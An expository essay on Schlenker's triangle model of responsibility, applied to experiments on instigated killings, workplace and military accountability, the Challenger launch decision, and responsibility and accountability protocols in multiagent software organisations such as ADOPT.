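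### When one person instructs another

The most recent experiments on intention involve two people who share responsibility for a death. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, asked British participants about a man, Adam, who tells another man, Ben, to attack a woman, Veronica. Ben attacks her and she dies. Criminal law in Britain and the United States generally treats the person who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the person who carries it out.

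In the first study, 90 participants assigned Ben 58% of the causal responsibility and 54% of the blame, and assigned Adam the rest. Ben got the larger share even though he said that he would not have attacked Veronica without Adam's instructions. The pattern also held in a second study of 256 people, some of whom read that the victim survived the attack but died later after a further event. Veronica, for example, was left with a damaged leg and fell down the stairs. Participants who read about a further event saw both men as less of a cause and recommended less punishment, but they did not assign significantly different blame.

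The experiments show a gap in the triangle model, though they weren't designed to test it. The rule against attacking people clearly applies to both men, so any difference between them should come from the identity-event link. The model describes that link mainly as control, and it isn't obvious which man had more. The 384 participants in the largest study estimated a 23% chance that Veronica would still have died without Ben, and a 15% chance without Adam. They also thought that Adam would probably have found somebody else if Ben had refused. Adam therefore seemed more necessary to the death, yet Ben received more of the blame. The model fits this result if control means carrying out the act oneself, but not if it means making the difference between life and death. It is unclear from the 1994 claim which kind of control matters more.

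Cheung and colleagues then varied what each man intended. Adam told Ben either to kill Veronica or only to "rough up" the victim, and Ben either meant to kill her or went too far. In a study of 136 people, participants judged Ben more harshly than Adam when Adam had wanted only an injury, but the difference was not significant when Adam had wanted her dead. The study of 384 people found the same tendency, although participants still judged Ben more harshly overall. The gap between the men was wider when Ben had intended to kill.

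Intention probably affected participants' judgments partly by making the death seem more foreseeable. When Adam wanted Veronica dead, participants' ratings of how foreseeable her death was to him rose from 50 to 77 out of 100. This somewhat supports Schlenker's decision to treat intention as part of a person's connection to the event, since someone who plans a death is better able to expect it and prevent it.

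The effects on punishment are harder to fit into the triangle model. In the same study, each man's intention to kill significantly increased the punishment people recommended for him. It did not significantly increase ratings of his blame or causal role when the researchers looked at each man separately. The contrast is close to the one between murder and manslaughter that Guglielmo uses against the model. If these results are right, people draw that distinction most clearly when they decide on a penalty, which the model doesn't try to explain.

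When Ben meant to kill, his average ratings reached the top of the scale in almost every condition, which may have hidden part of the effect of his intention. Even the milder versions of the stories involved a planned assault, so a comparison with a real accident might have shown a much larger effect. The 384-person study also does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that Adam's intention to kill reduced the blame on Ben, because Ben's blame on its own did not change significantly.

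The stories also gave Ben no duty to obey Adam. "He told me to" explained why Ben acted, but it was not a rule that bound him. An employee or a soldier is in a different position, because an instruction may itself be a prescription, and refusing it may be a failure of duty.

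## Responsibility inside institutions

The people who run an organisation decide how clear its instructions are, who receives them and what equipment comes with them. They can therefore strengthen or weaken all three links in the triangle before anyone acts. Schlenker took up this use of the theory in *Personal responsibility: Applications of the triangle model*, a 1997 chapter in a series on organisational behaviour.

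Employers want something different from the model than a person assigning blame does. The visitor on the step wants to know whose fault it is, while Luca's manager wants him to open the door. She cares a great deal about his felt responsibility because she can't watch him all night. In much of the research on organisations, workers therefore report how responsible they feel, whereas participants in the 1994 studies judged somebody else.

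### Whether supervision makes people feel responsible

Supervision could easily weaken an employee's sense of responsibility. If the manager checks the door camera every hour, Luca may start opening the door because he is being watched and neglect it when the camera is off. In *Doing the right thing in the workplace*, Dose and Klimoski (1995) addressed the dilemma of employers who wanted employees to manage themselves but also felt a need to keep some outside control. They argued that having to answer to someone can make employees feel more responsible if it clarifies what they should do, makes the task seem significant, and leaves them with a sense of control.

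The hourly camera check does none of this, but a short weekly talk might do all of it if the manager tells Luca what she expects, explains that an elderly resident once waited in the snow, and lets him decide how to cover the door during his break.

Clear expectations strengthen the event-prescription link, and a sense of control strengthens the identity-event link. Dose and Klimoski's article overlaps with the triangle model here without citing the triangle paper, though it does cite Schlenker's work from 1986 and 1989. It has no close equivalent of the prescription-identity link. Dose and Klimoski thought success depended mainly on the relationship between the employee and the person the employee answers to.

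Their article offered propositions for other researchers to test, and later evidence on accountability at work is mixed. In a review, Hall and colleagues report that Thoms, Dose and Scott (2002) found that workers who feel more accountable to managers and coworkers tend to be more satisfied with their jobs. But Hall and colleagues also link accountability to tension at work, wasted resources, age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

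According to Hall and colleagues, people typically think more carefully if they learn before a decision that they will have to explain it to someone whose views they don't know. If they know what that person wants, they often choose whatever is easiest to defend. A manager who wants Luca's honest judgement about a suspicious caller should therefore not tell him beforehand that she hates complaints.

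The review describes a 2009 model in which Burke and Saks applied all three links to getting employees to use their training. If Luca takes a course on the new door panel, his manager could tell him beforehand that she expects him to use what he learns, give him the chance to use it, and make the skill part of his role as the building's doorman.

### Surveys of soldiers

Thomas Britt, who co-wrote the 1994 paper, became a research psychologist in the US Army and tested the model on soldiers abroad. He described surveys from three deployments in Military Review (1998), the Army's professional journal. In his account, how responsible a soldier feels depends on the three links and on how important the rules, the event and the identity are to the soldier. Someone who cares more about being a warrior than a peacekeeper may feel less responsible on a peacekeeping mission, even if the rules are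 clear.

The soldiers in Saudi Arabia belonged to a Patriot air defence task force. The researchers used different statements in Kuwait and Haiti, and asked about morale instead of responsibility.

| Part of the model | Statement used in Saudi Arabia | Statement used in Kuwait and Haiti |
|---|---|---|
| Event-prescription link | "Guidelines for my job are clear." | "I am briefed regularly by my leaders." |
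| Prescription-identity link | "I am doing what I was trained to do." | Nearly the same |
| Identity-event link | "I have personal control over my job." | "What I am doing during this deployment helps accomplish the mission." |
| Importance | "What I am doing on this mission is important." | Nearly the same |
| Result | Feeling responsible, committed or disconnected | "My personal morale is good right now." |

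Among soldiers in Saudi Arabia, each link helped predict at least one of the measured feelings. The soldiers felt most responsible and committed, and least disconnected from their jobs, when they rated all three links highly. Those who thought their work was important also felt more responsible for it.

A unit assigned to guard duty, although its soldiers had trained for other work, provided a more demanding test. After group discussions, the researchers predicted that these soldiers would report less control and a poorer match with their training than the other units, but equally clear rules. The survey confirmed these predictions, and the guards also felt less responsible and less committed. When the researchers adjusted statistically for control and training, the differences in responsibility and commitment disappeared. General discontent is a less likely explanation for the guards' low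 ratings, because they did not rate the rules lower than the other units did. This is the best evidence in Britt's article that weak links reduce felt responsibility.

Britt's statement about training measures whether the job suits a soldier's idea of himself, whereas the prescription-identity link in the 1994 claim concerns whether the rules bind him. An order to stand guard binds a soldier whatever his training, and his commander will hold him responsible if an intruder gets past him. A poor fit may explain why a guard feels little responsibility, but it is a weak excuse for neglecting his duty.

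The surveys in Kuwait and Haiti are less informative about the model. Morale was highest among soldiers who had regular briefings, did what they had trained for and thought they were contributing to the mission, but soldiers can have high morale without feeling responsible. Regular briefings may improve morale simply because soldiers like leaders who talk to them. Contributing to a mission is also different from having control, since an army cook who follows a menu from headquarters makes a large contribution but few decisions.

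Britt does not give the number of soldiers in any of the surveys. Surveys like these also cannot show whether knowing the rules came before feeling responsible, because a soldier who already feels responsible may make more effort to learn the rules.

Britt also argued that soldiers who suspect their senior officers don't really value peacekeeping will feel less responsible for it and less committed to it. This is plausible, but none of the survey statements he quotes is about what leaders value.

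Peacekeeping strains all three links. The rules may change suddenly if one side starts an uprising, soldiers may doubt that the work has anything to do with their careers, and they may have to watch atrocities without intervening. Britt advised leaders to explain what counts as success, provide the right training and give soldiers more autonomy. He suggested that soldiers whose rules allow little freedom could see their restraint as a form of control, since ignoring taunts helps to prevent violence.

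That advice is sound for taunts, because a soldier controls whether he answers one. It would be cruel to extend it to an atrocity that his orders forbid him to stop. A leader who makes soldiers feel more in control than they are may only make them feel guilty for things they could not have changed.

### The job, the person and the boss

If Britt is right, a manager can make employees feel more responsible by improving their jobs. *Personal Responsibility in the Financial Services Industry* (Monahan, 2015) found little support for this among 200 full-time employees of The Hartford, an American insurance company. Employees' beliefs about themselves strongly predicted how much responsibility they attributed to themselves, but their beliefs about their jobs did not predict it independently. Employees with a greater sense of responsibility also expressed stronger intentions to help.

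Monahan measured locus of control, which is how far people think that what happens to them depends on their own actions, and self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to do what a situation requires. Both are close to the identity-event link, so the results don't contradict the triangle model. They suggest that some people bring a sense of control to work, and that a manager may have less influence over it than she hopes.

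The strong relationship between locus of control and responsibility may also come partly from how the two are defined. Monahan describes personal responsibility as a tendency to attribute the consequences of one's actions to oneself. People who think that outcomes depend on their own actions will tend to do this, so locus of control would predict responsibility even if it had no separate influence on it. All the employees worked for one company, and if their jobs were similar, there may not have been enough variation to show how a much better or worse job would affect responsibility.

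*Exploring Personal Responsibility for Participation in Organizational Processes* (DePasquale, 1999) reports a result that is harder to explain with the model. The participants were 219 employees of a bearings plant in Virginia, which had a safety programme in which employees observed work using a checklist of critical behaviours. DePasquale expected workers to feel more responsible for taking part if they had more personal control, trusted management, belonged to a close group or saw themselves as closely connected to others. Of these, only trust in management predicted felt responsibility.

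Personal control's failure as a predictor counts against a simple reading of the model, in which more control always brings more responsibility. But the predictors did not include how clear the programme's rules were, or whether workers thought taking part was their job. If the three links combine by multiplication, control will make little difference to workers who think the programme is someone else's job. The study therefore tests at most one link, not how the three work together.

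The importance of trust is closer to what Dose and Klimoski expected. A worker who distrusts management may suspect that the safety programme exists to impress an inspector, and its rules will then seem less binding. Trust could therefore work through the prescription-identity link, although DePasquale did not test this.

It is also unclear how much felt responsibility mattered at the plant. In the full statistical model, it had no significant relationship with involvement in the programme. In separate analyses, however, DePasquale found that it predicted both how many observations workers carried out and how involved they said they were, even after controlling for conscientiousness.

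*Promoting employee responsibility-taking* (Zlupko, 2025) offers stronger evidence that leaders can increase responsibility-taking, because one of its two studies was a randomized experiment. Responsibility-taking here means fulfilling existing commitments and taking ownership of new tasks. Leaders who supported employees' autonomy increased it, while controlling leaders did not. The effect came through employees' perceptions that the leader met their needs for competence and connection with others. Giving people freedom may therefore work partly because it shows confidence in them.

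Zlupko's experiment also primed some participants to work urgently and others to work carefully. The urgent group was less willing to take responsibility if the leader gave no good reason why the work mattered. Leadership style made no significant difference in the careful group. A manager who rushes Luca should at least explain why the work matters.

These studies are hard to combine because each measured something different: feeling responsible for a job, attributing consequences to oneself, feeling obliged to join a programme, or taking on tasks. Jønsson and Fasano describe this problem in the wider field. Their main search of relevant journals found 192 articles with "responsibility" in the title. They judged 25 relevant to individuals' own sense of responsibility at work, and none of these was a theoretical article about it. Searching by title will have missed studies that use another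 name for the same thing, but the shortage is large enough to suggest a real gap.

A proposed shared definition of subjective responsibility is feeling obligated to take initiative or precautions to bring about success and avoid errors in something of value. The soldiers who felt responsible for their performance come close to meeting this definition, but an employee who merely accepts blame afterwards does not.

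Jønsson and Fasano also suggest that failure can make people feel less responsible in future. A one-day survey would record Luca's lack of interest but miss the months of broken locks that caused it. Their theory still needs testing, but it gives researchers a good reason to follow the same workers over time.

### Conflicting rules and the Challenger disaster

Strengthening the links becomes harder when an institution has to satisfy several outside groups. The space shuttle Challenger exploded soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission on the accident found failures of communication and management. Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, thought this focus too narrow and asked what NASA had been trying to do for the people and bodies it answered to.

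Romzek and Dubnick distinguished four kinds of accountability. Bureaucratic accountability comes from supervisors and internal rules, and legal accountability comes from outside bodies that can enforce obligations. Professional accountability relies on experts to follow the standards of their field. Political accountability means responding to groups such as elected officials and the public.

Each kind gives people prescriptions to follow, and Romzek and Dubnick accepted that NASA faced legitimate demands. But they argued that trying to meet political and bureaucratic demands had distracted NASA from the professional standards that had been its strength in the 1960s. Schwartz and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2004) summarize them as blaming the disaster largely on pressure to produce results. That pressure was an important part of their argument, but a conflict between legitimate demands is harder to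 fix than a bad demand, because the agency can't simply drop one of them.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against flying in the cold because they were worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. NASA questioned their evidence, and the company's team asked for a break to confer. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, senior managers then reversed the recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement. One of the managers had been told to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management one".

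In the triangle model, the remark invited him to change his identity. As an engineer, he had to judge whether the joint was safe, and as a manager he also had to consider the customer and the schedule. The prescriptions had not changed during the break, but the remark changed which of them seemed to apply to him.

Luca had a similar conflict when the bell rang while he was giving first aid, and hiring a second person would have solved it. That would not have been enough at Morton Thiokol, which already had separate engineers and managers. Dividing the roles turned a conflict within one person into a disagreement between the two groups about the launch, and the managers won because they had more authority. A better remedy would have been a rule, set beforehand, that managers could not overrule engineers on whether it was safe to fly.

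The managers could also probably guess which answer NASA, their audience, preferred, since it had just challenged the recommendation against launching. The research on accountability suggests that people in this position may look for the answer that is easiest to defend to their audience. That is consistent with what happened, but it can't show what the managers were thinking.

Romzek and Dubnick warned that the reforms after the accident were moving NASA even further from professional accountability and could make its problems worse. The triangle model gives a reason to take the warning seriously, because new rules that conflict with the old ones weaken the event-prescription link. The danger extends beyond NASA. *Cross pressures of accountability* (Romzek and Ingraham, 2000), a study of the plane crash involving US commerce secretary Ron Brown, describes a gap between the expectations behind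 management reforms and how accountability worked in an organisation based on command.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a disaster, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. TU Delft's *The challenger launch decision*, a text for engineering students, raises it by asking whether it was clear who was responsible for what before the launch.

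Having more people involved does not necessarily make each one less responsible. Suppose five residents each have a key and see the visitor in the rain. Any of them could let him in, so all five have control. The triangle model is applied to one actor at a time, and its central claim does not require their shares of responsibility to add up to 100%. Each resident may *feel* less responsible because the others are there, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, but the visitor can reasonably be annoyed with all of them.

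The harder case is when an institution divides up the parts of control. To prevent an accident, someone needs to know about the danger and have the authority to act. Morton Thiokol's engineers knew about the danger but could not stop the launch. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center in Alabama, reports the commission's view that officials at Marshall knew of the hazard but failed to inform senior officials in the shuttle programme. The engineers could therefore say they had no power to stop the launch, and the senior officials could say they didn't know about the hazard. Both excuses could be true, and both concern the identity-event link.

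The people in the middle knew of the danger and could have told those with the power to stop the launch. The commission placed the main blame on communication and management at Marshall, which is roughly what the triangle model would predict. But that agreement does not settle whether the blame was fair. If these people would have faced trouble for delaying the launch, they had less freedom to act than their positions suggest.

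A common remedy is to name one responsible person in advance. Zlupko describes how Steve Jobs introduced the "directly responsible individual" at Apple, who answers for a project's progress or failure. A former employee explained that important work at a fast-growing company can go undone because everyone is busy, even if nobody is irresponsible. Assigning the task to a named person prevents people from assuming that somebody else is doing it.

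Apple's practice of naming a responsible individual strengthens the prescription-identity link, but it does not give that person more control. If her project depends on three departments that can ignore her, she has a duty that she lacks the power to carry out. The practice works only if she also gets the information and authority that the institution had divided among other people.

### Whether an institution can be the actor

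One response to the problem of many hands is to put the institution itself at the identity corner. NASA had a role, commitments and aims, and some rules applied to the agency rather than to any particular engineer. It also had powers that no individual employee had, such as setting a launch schedule and deciding how to spend a budget. The triangle model describes how people judge responsibility, and people commonly speak as if an institution can be responsible, so there is no obvious reason to exclude institutions from that corner.

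Felt responsibility is different because only individuals can report it. Britt could ask a soldier whether he felt responsible, but nobody can fill in the questionnaire as the Army. An officer can answer only for herself or give the Army's official position. Jønsson and Fasano accordingly treat corporate social responsibility as a goal that an organisation pursues, and ask separately whether its employees feel responsible for it, since an organisation can have the goal even if none of its employees care about it.

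Treating the institution as the only actor also carries a moral risk. "The agency failed" may be true, but it can become an excuse for the manager who reversed the recommendation. Blaming only the manager, however, overlooks the pressure from above and the gaps in information that a new manager in the same job would also face. The chapter *Meso-level theory of accountability in organizations* (2008) argues that single-level accounts of workplace accountability are incomplete and misleading, because people answer to each other both individually and through teams and divisions.

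It is most useful to draw a separate triangle for each actor and specify the event it describes. For the manager at Morton Thiokol, the event is the decision to reverse the recommendation. For NASA, it is how the agency weighed its obligations over many years and let professional standards count for less. The evidence also differs, since a record of the meeting bears on the manager's control, while budgets, schedules and earlier launch decisions bear on the agency's.

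Applying the model to institutions is an extension that still needs testing, because the 1994 studies and Britt's surveys concerned individuals. An experiment could vary how clear an institution's obligations are and how much control it has, then ask people to judge the institution and its employees separately. It would be especially useful to know whether people hold an employee less responsible when they learn that the institution was also at fault.

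The distinction already matters in Luca's building. If he was asleep when the visitor rang, he is responsible for not opening the door. If the owners had ignored his reports of a broken lock for six months, they are responsible for leaving him without a working door. Both could be true on the same night, and the lock would still need repair even if the owners disciplined Luca.

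## How an artificial agent accepts duties with a role

Luca's building relies on roles, rules and equipment, and programmers have organised software in much the same way. An agent organisation is a multiagent system that divides a goal among roles, which separate software agents then take on. The agents may belong to different firms and have goals of their own, so the organisation can't assume that they will do what it tells them. (Words such as "accept" and "refuse" here name messages that programs send. They do not imply that software feels bound by anything.)

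### From a goal to an obligation

In *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018) explained the usual arrangement with the example of building a house, using JaCaMo, a well-known platform for programming agent organisations. ("MAS" stands for multiagent systems.) A designer gives JaCaMo three descriptions. The first lists the roles, such as plumber, and the groups they belong to. The second breaks the goal into subgoals and bundles these into missions. The third sets out norms for which missions the holder of each role may or must take on.

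In her lecture, Baroglio showed the top of the breakdown as a formula:

house built = frame · (interior ∧ exterior)

The dot means the frame has to come first. The ∧ means the house needs both an interior and an exterior, which the agents can build in either order or at the same time. Building the frame consists of preparing the site, laying the floors and putting up the walls, in that order.

Suppose an agent called companyA adopts the role of plumber. A norm ties this role to the plumbing mission, so the organisation issues an obligation to commit to it, and companyA commits. Once the frame is ready, the organisation issues a second obligation, to get the plumbing installed. This triggers a plan, which is a course of action that companyA's programmer wrote in advance. The agent carries out the plan and marks the goal as achieved.

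### Why obligations fail

This works only if companyA has a suitable plan. Suppose Giacomo, the agent that commissioned the house, decides during construction to add air conditioning and gives the job to the plumber, companyA. JaCaMo allows this because Giacomo can create new goals while the agents are working and attach them to roles that agents already hold. But companyA has no plan for installing air conditioning, so the obligation has no effect.

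It is hard to say whose failure this is. companyA could not have foreseen the request when it became the plumber, Giacomo was allowed to make it, and the platform had no information about what companyA could do. Repeating the order doesn't help. According to Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio's *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, the organisational part of JaCaMo keeps issuing an unmet obligation to the same agent.

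Baroglio called this problem lack of capability and paired it with convenience, where the agent could do the task but would rather accept the sanction. Suppose companyA can install air conditioning but would lose 500 euros of other work by doing so, while the penalty for ignoring the obligation is 300 euros (both figures are invented). An agent that minimises its losses will pay the penalty.

A 600-euro penalty would change that agent's decision, but it would not fix a lack of capability. Giacomo can't tell which problem it faces because the organisation can't inspect companyA's code.

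In the lecture, Baroglio moved from these two problems to sociologists such as Durkheim and Parsons, who thought that obligation alone could not explain why people act, and then to the triangle model. The group had already cited Schlenker's model in 2018 in *Accountability and Responsibility in Agent Organizations*, which proposed adding an explicit account of responsibility to agent organisations. Baldoni and Baroglio wrote the paper with colleagues including Olivier Boissier, a computer scientist in Saint-Étienne.

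In Schlenker's model, an obligation supplies a prescription and applies it to whoever holds the role, but it does not strengthen the link between identity and event. companyA can therefore have a clear duty and no means of carrying it out. Baroglio did not analyse the failures link by link, but she placed the whole triangle inside the agent, so an organisation can rely on the responsibilities an agent perceives only if the agent declares them.

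### What the agent declares

The group calls this declaration a responsibility assumption and writes it R(x, q). By making it, agent x accepts that others may consider x in a position to bring about condition q. The plumber in the house example declares R(pl, plumbing installed), where "pl" stands for whichever agent holds the role.

An agent can accept responsibility for work that other agents do. A manager called fm declares R(fm, frame), although other agents prepare the site, lay the floors and build the walls. In their paper on robustness, Baldoni and colleagues allow for this by including cases where x has some control over another agent that will bring about q.

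According to the same paper, an agent that takes on a role and its responsibilities declares that it is aware of the duties it may have to perform and that it has a plan for each, which an obligation will trigger. The organisation can therefore tell which agents are receptive to which obligations, and Giacomo would know not to send the air-conditioning job to a plumber that had never made such a declaration.

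But Baldoni and colleagues stress that nobody has verified the declaration. It does not show that the agent has the ability, will be willing when the time comes, or will succeed. Similarly, a job applicant who ticks a box marked "can drive" can't easily say later that nobody mentioned driving, but the employer still hasn't seen him drive. R(x, q) also doesn't specify who may ask the agent for an explanation if q never happens. The group uses separate accountability relations for that.

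Baroglio distinguished two sources of these responsibilities. Role responsibilities follow from the norms that connect a role to its goals, so a designer can work out before any agent applies that the plumber will be responsible for the plumbing. Agent responsibilities come from conditions that agents set for playing their roles, so they depend on which agent applies. One plumber may need the water turned off beforehand, while another may turn it off itself.

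Such a condition can create a duty for another agent. *The AThOS Project*, by Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, gives the example of a painter who has agreed to paint a wall white at a fixed price. Another worker prepares the wall with leftover dark filler, and the painter can no longer do the job for that price. It is unclear who should answer for this, since nobody had told the other worker that the colour mattered. If the painter had made a white wall a condition of taking the role, the organisation could have added this requirement to the other worker's job description. That worker would then have had to accept it, and would have known not to use dark filler.

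### Taking on a role

The group had also designed a protocol, ADOPT (accountability-driven organization programming technique), through which an agent and an organisation agree on the agent's duties. The protocol records duties as social commitments rather than with R(x, q). A commitment is written C(x, y, p, q), which means that x promises y to bring about q if p happens. If p happens and q does not, x has violated the commitment. Only the agent that must keep a commitment can make it, whereas the organisation's norms can impose an obligation.

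In the full version of the protocol, the organisation first sends an agent a call for a role. The call describes the role and its powers, which are the ways its holder can change the state of the organisation, such as marking a goal as achieved. A power is different from a capability. As *The AThOS Project* explains, the organisation can give an agent the power to prepare a wall, but the agent has to supply the skill.

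The agent can refuse the role, which creates no commitment, or propose itself. By proposing itself, it promises to make a further commitment about each of the listed powers if the organisation accepts. If the organisation rejects the proposal, the promise expires.

After accepting a role, the agent sends one more message to report whether it has adopted the role. A report of success creates the commitments about powers. Under each commitment, if the agent has promised another party that it will use a power, it also has a duty to the organisation to use it. A report of failure violates the agent's original promise.

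*The AThOS Project* gives a shorter version in which the agent asks for the role instead of waiting for a call. The organisation accepts, and the agent commits to using its powers on demand. In both versions the agent learns what the powers are before it is bound to use them. It doesn't yet learn every goal the organisation may later ask it to achieve, so the air-conditioning problem requires a second round of messages.

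### Agreeing on a goal

As the plumber, companyA doesn't have to install anything yet. Under ADOPT, Giacomo must first send a call for the particular goal. companyA can refuse, again without breaking any commitment, or propose to achieve the goal on stated conditions, which the protocol calls provisions. In Baldoni and colleagues' example, companyA asks for the walls to be built before it installs the air conditioning. This commits it to agreeing to the job if Giacomo accepts the provision and then requests the goal.

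Giacomo can reject the provision, which releases companyA, or accept it. By accepting, Giacomo promises to have the walls built if it requests the air conditioning and companyA agrees to install it. Building the walls costs money, so under the protocol Giacomo waits for a final answer before having them built.

Giacomo then sends the request. companyA can still refuse, but it would now violate its commitment to agree. If it agrees, it makes the commitment that matters most:

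C(companyA, Giacomo, walls built, air conditioning installed)

Each side can now demand something from the other. companyA can demand that Giacomo supply the walls. If Giacomo reports that it could not, it has broken its promise, and companyA has no duty to install the air conditioning. If Giacomo reports that the walls are ready, companyA must install it. companyA then reports success or failure, and a report of failure means that it has violated its commitment.

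Baldoni and colleagues argued that, for every commitment in the protocol, the parties can keep it or the other side can release the agent that made it. This is useful because the protocol could otherwise bind agents to commitments they could never keep. The argument doesn't show that any particular agent will keep its commitments.

The programmer also decides whether companyA should accept a goal. In the sample code, an agent checks whether a goal counts as acceptable and whether it needs a provision, and then replies. The published lines do not check whether the agent has a plan for the goal. A careless programmer could therefore mark air conditioning as acceptable without writing a plan for it, and companyA would take on a duty that it couldn't perform.

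The group holds the agent to what it declared. If an agent proposes inadequate provisions for an impossible goal and the organisation accepts them, the goal still won't be met, and Giacomo, for example, won't have any air conditioning. But the agent is accountable, because its proposal implied that the goal was possible. This is sensible, since the organisation can't see the agent's code, and it gives programmers a reason to be careful.

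It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and take unwillingness for inability. If no agent offers to achieve a goal, Baldoni and colleagues treat the goal as effectively impossible for that group. But in their account, an agent that refuses a goal gives no reason. Every agent might be able to install the air conditioning but have better-paid work. Giacomo should then offer more money, whereas if none of them knew how to do it, Giacomo should look for another firm. Giacomo still can't tell which is the case, but at least learns of the refusals before relying on anyone.

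### Where the three links fit

The ADOPT paper does not cite Schlenker or match its messages to his three links. The table below is an interpretation of how the messages and links correspond.

| Step in the protocol | Link it mainly affects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation discloses the role's powers | Identity-event | Powers are part of the agent's means of acting |
| The agent adopts the role | Prescription-identity | The agent binds itself to the duties that come with the powers |
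| The organisation calls for a goal | Event-prescription | The call specifies what the agent should bring about |
| The two sides settle the provisions | Identity-event | The agent names what it needs but does not control |
| The organisation requests the goal and the agent agrees | Prescription-identity | The goal becomes this agent's duty |
| The organisation supplies the provisions | Identity-event | The agent gets the conditions that it lacked |
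| The agent reports success or failure | None | The report describes the event without changing the links |

The argument about control comes closest to one of Schlenker's links, the identity-event link. It holds that only the agent knows whether it has control over a goal, so by accepting the goal it implicitly claims to have control. The definition of control, however, comes from other research on multiagent systems rather than from Schlenker. Baroglio made the direct connection with the triangle in her lecture, where she also said that agents reveal the responsibilities they perceive when they accept being accountable.

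ADOPT is stricter about consent than the triangle model. Under one of its principles, an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted. In Schlenker's model, an actor's identity can bind them to a rule without their agreement. For example, a student who never agreed to keep quiet in a lecture can still be responsible for making noise.

Requiring consent makes sense for a plumber, because Giacomo can hire somebody else if companyA refuses. It makes less sense for duties that every agent should have, such as not ruining another agent's work. Baldoni and colleagues call these duties negative accountability and mostly leave them for later research. An organisation could make them a condition of every role, but it would have to think of them in advance and could easily miss one, as the dark filler example shows.

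Under another of the paper's rules, the first agent in a sequence to fail is accountable for its own goal and for the later goals that depend on it. This fits poorly with the paper's emphasis on consent, because companyA could have to answer for unpainted walls if it never finished the pipes, although it agreed only to do the plumbing. This outcome is fair if companyA knew that the painter was waiting, so the organisation should tell agents, before they accept a goal, which other goals depend on it.

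### What a yes-or-no declaration leaves out

The triangle model motivates this work but is not part of its mathematics. Baroglio's lecture reproduces definitions and examples from the 2018 paper that cited Schlenker. None of the definitions measures how clear a rule is or how strongly a role binds its holder. They include control, but as something an agent either has or lacks. For a basic task such as installing the plumbing, they rely on the responsible agent's own declaration.

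An agent organisation has all three corners of the triangle: norms contain the prescriptions, a role is part of the agent's identity, and the task with its result is the event. But the software doesn't calculate how strong the links between them are. If an agent weighed those links, it would do so privately, and the organisation would see only whether it made the declaration.

Suppose two firms apply to be the plumber. For both, the rules are clear and the role is binding, so their first two links are 0.9 on an invented scale from 0 to 1. One firm has reliable equipment, so its third link, the identity-event link, is also 0.9. The other has a pump that often breaks down, so its identity-event link is 0.4. If both declare R(x, plumbing installed), the organisation has the same record for each and no reason to prefer the better-equipped firm.

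Both declarations could be sincere, because Baroglio writes that the links must be strong for an individual to perceive a responsibility, but doesn't specify how strong. A cautious firm might decline unless every link is above 0.8, while an ambitious one might accept at 0.4. An organisation that takes the first firm to say yes could therefore favour overconfidence.

A missing declaration is just as uninformative. A firm might hold back because the instructions are vague, because it thinks the job belongs to the electrician, or because it has no pump. Depending on the reason, Giacomo would have to rewrite the instructions, settle the division of work or lend a pump. ADOPT recovers some of this information through provisions, since a firm that asks for a pump reveals which link is weak. A firm could also ask for clearer instructions, but the papers' examples of provisions concern preparatory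 work such as building walls.

A yes-or-no declaration is still reasonable, because Giacomo needs to know whether anyone has taken the job, and "40% responsible for the plumbing" would be difficult to enforce. The agent would also supply the percentage itself, so it would be no easier to check than a yes. People make a similar compromise when they sign a roster, which doesn't record how confident they are about working the lock. An organisation would probably learn more by asking agents why they refuse jobs and recording which jobs they finish.

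Neither measure would help if circumstances changed after the agent accepted. Luca loses control over the door when the lock jams, and the triangle model allows for this because people can judge each link again for each event. R(x, q) contains an agent and a condition but no date. If companyA's pump breaks a week after it becomes the plumber, its declaration will not change, and the organisation will keep sending it plumbing work until companyA reports the fault or fails to do the job.

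## How an artificial agent answers for what it accepted

When companyA's pump breaks, another agent has to find out before anyone can lend companyA a pump or hire a different plumber. companyA's declaration records that it accepted the plumbing, but doesn't give anyone the right to ask why it hasn't installed the pipes. Baroglio saw the same gap in felt responsibility, which she placed inside the agent, where others can't see it.

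In Baroglio's university example, every department felt responsible for data protection, but the Dean couldn't tell whom to question about a leak or by what right. She traced this to the period before the complaint, when the departments had not done their checks in a way they could report later and had not agreed on who was entitled to question them. The information the Dean needed was somewhere in the university, but somebody had to find it.

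Under Baroglio's proposal, the Dean gets the right to request proof that a department complied, and the department names a person who knows about this right and accepts the duty to answer. This should also improve the checks, since someone who expects to show proof later will probably keep records along the way. Baroglio drew on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who thought that people organise their activities so that others can see what they have done.

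### The right to ask

The Turin group writes an accountability as A(x, y, r, u), where agent x is the account-giver and y is the account-taker. Once condition r holds, y has permission to ask x for an account of u, and x must provide it.

In the house-building example, an agent called bl lays the floors and builds the walls. It answers to fm, the manager of the frame. A slightly simplified version of their accountability is:

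A(bl, fm, site prepared, site prepared · floors laid · walls built)

Under this accountability, fm can't demand anything from the builder until the site is ready. (Baroglio's own version has one accountability for the floors and another for the walls.)

The duty to build still comes from the organisation's norms. Baldoni and colleagues say that an accountability does not oblige x to bring about u, so the builder could fail to put up the walls and still satisfy the accountability by explaining what happened. It could also build perfect walls and violate the accountability by refusing to supply proof, which would matter if an inspector had to certify the house.

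Agent organisations usually don't give agents a separate right to ask for an explanation. Baroglio pointed out that a bricklayer waiting for the site to be prepared has no way to find out about a delay. It may be able to work out which agent is preparing the site, but the organisation hasn't authorised it to question that agent. According to Baldoni and colleagues, ordinary commitments between agents have a similar weakness, because if x breaks a promise to y, y can complain but can't make x explain.

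### What remains of a plan

To know which account is due, the organisation has to follow the work as it progresses. The group does this with residuation, a method for calculating what is left of a plan after an event. The expression u/e means "what remains of u once e has happened". For the builder's plan, the calculation is:

(site prepared · floors laid · walls built) / site prepared = floors laid · walls built

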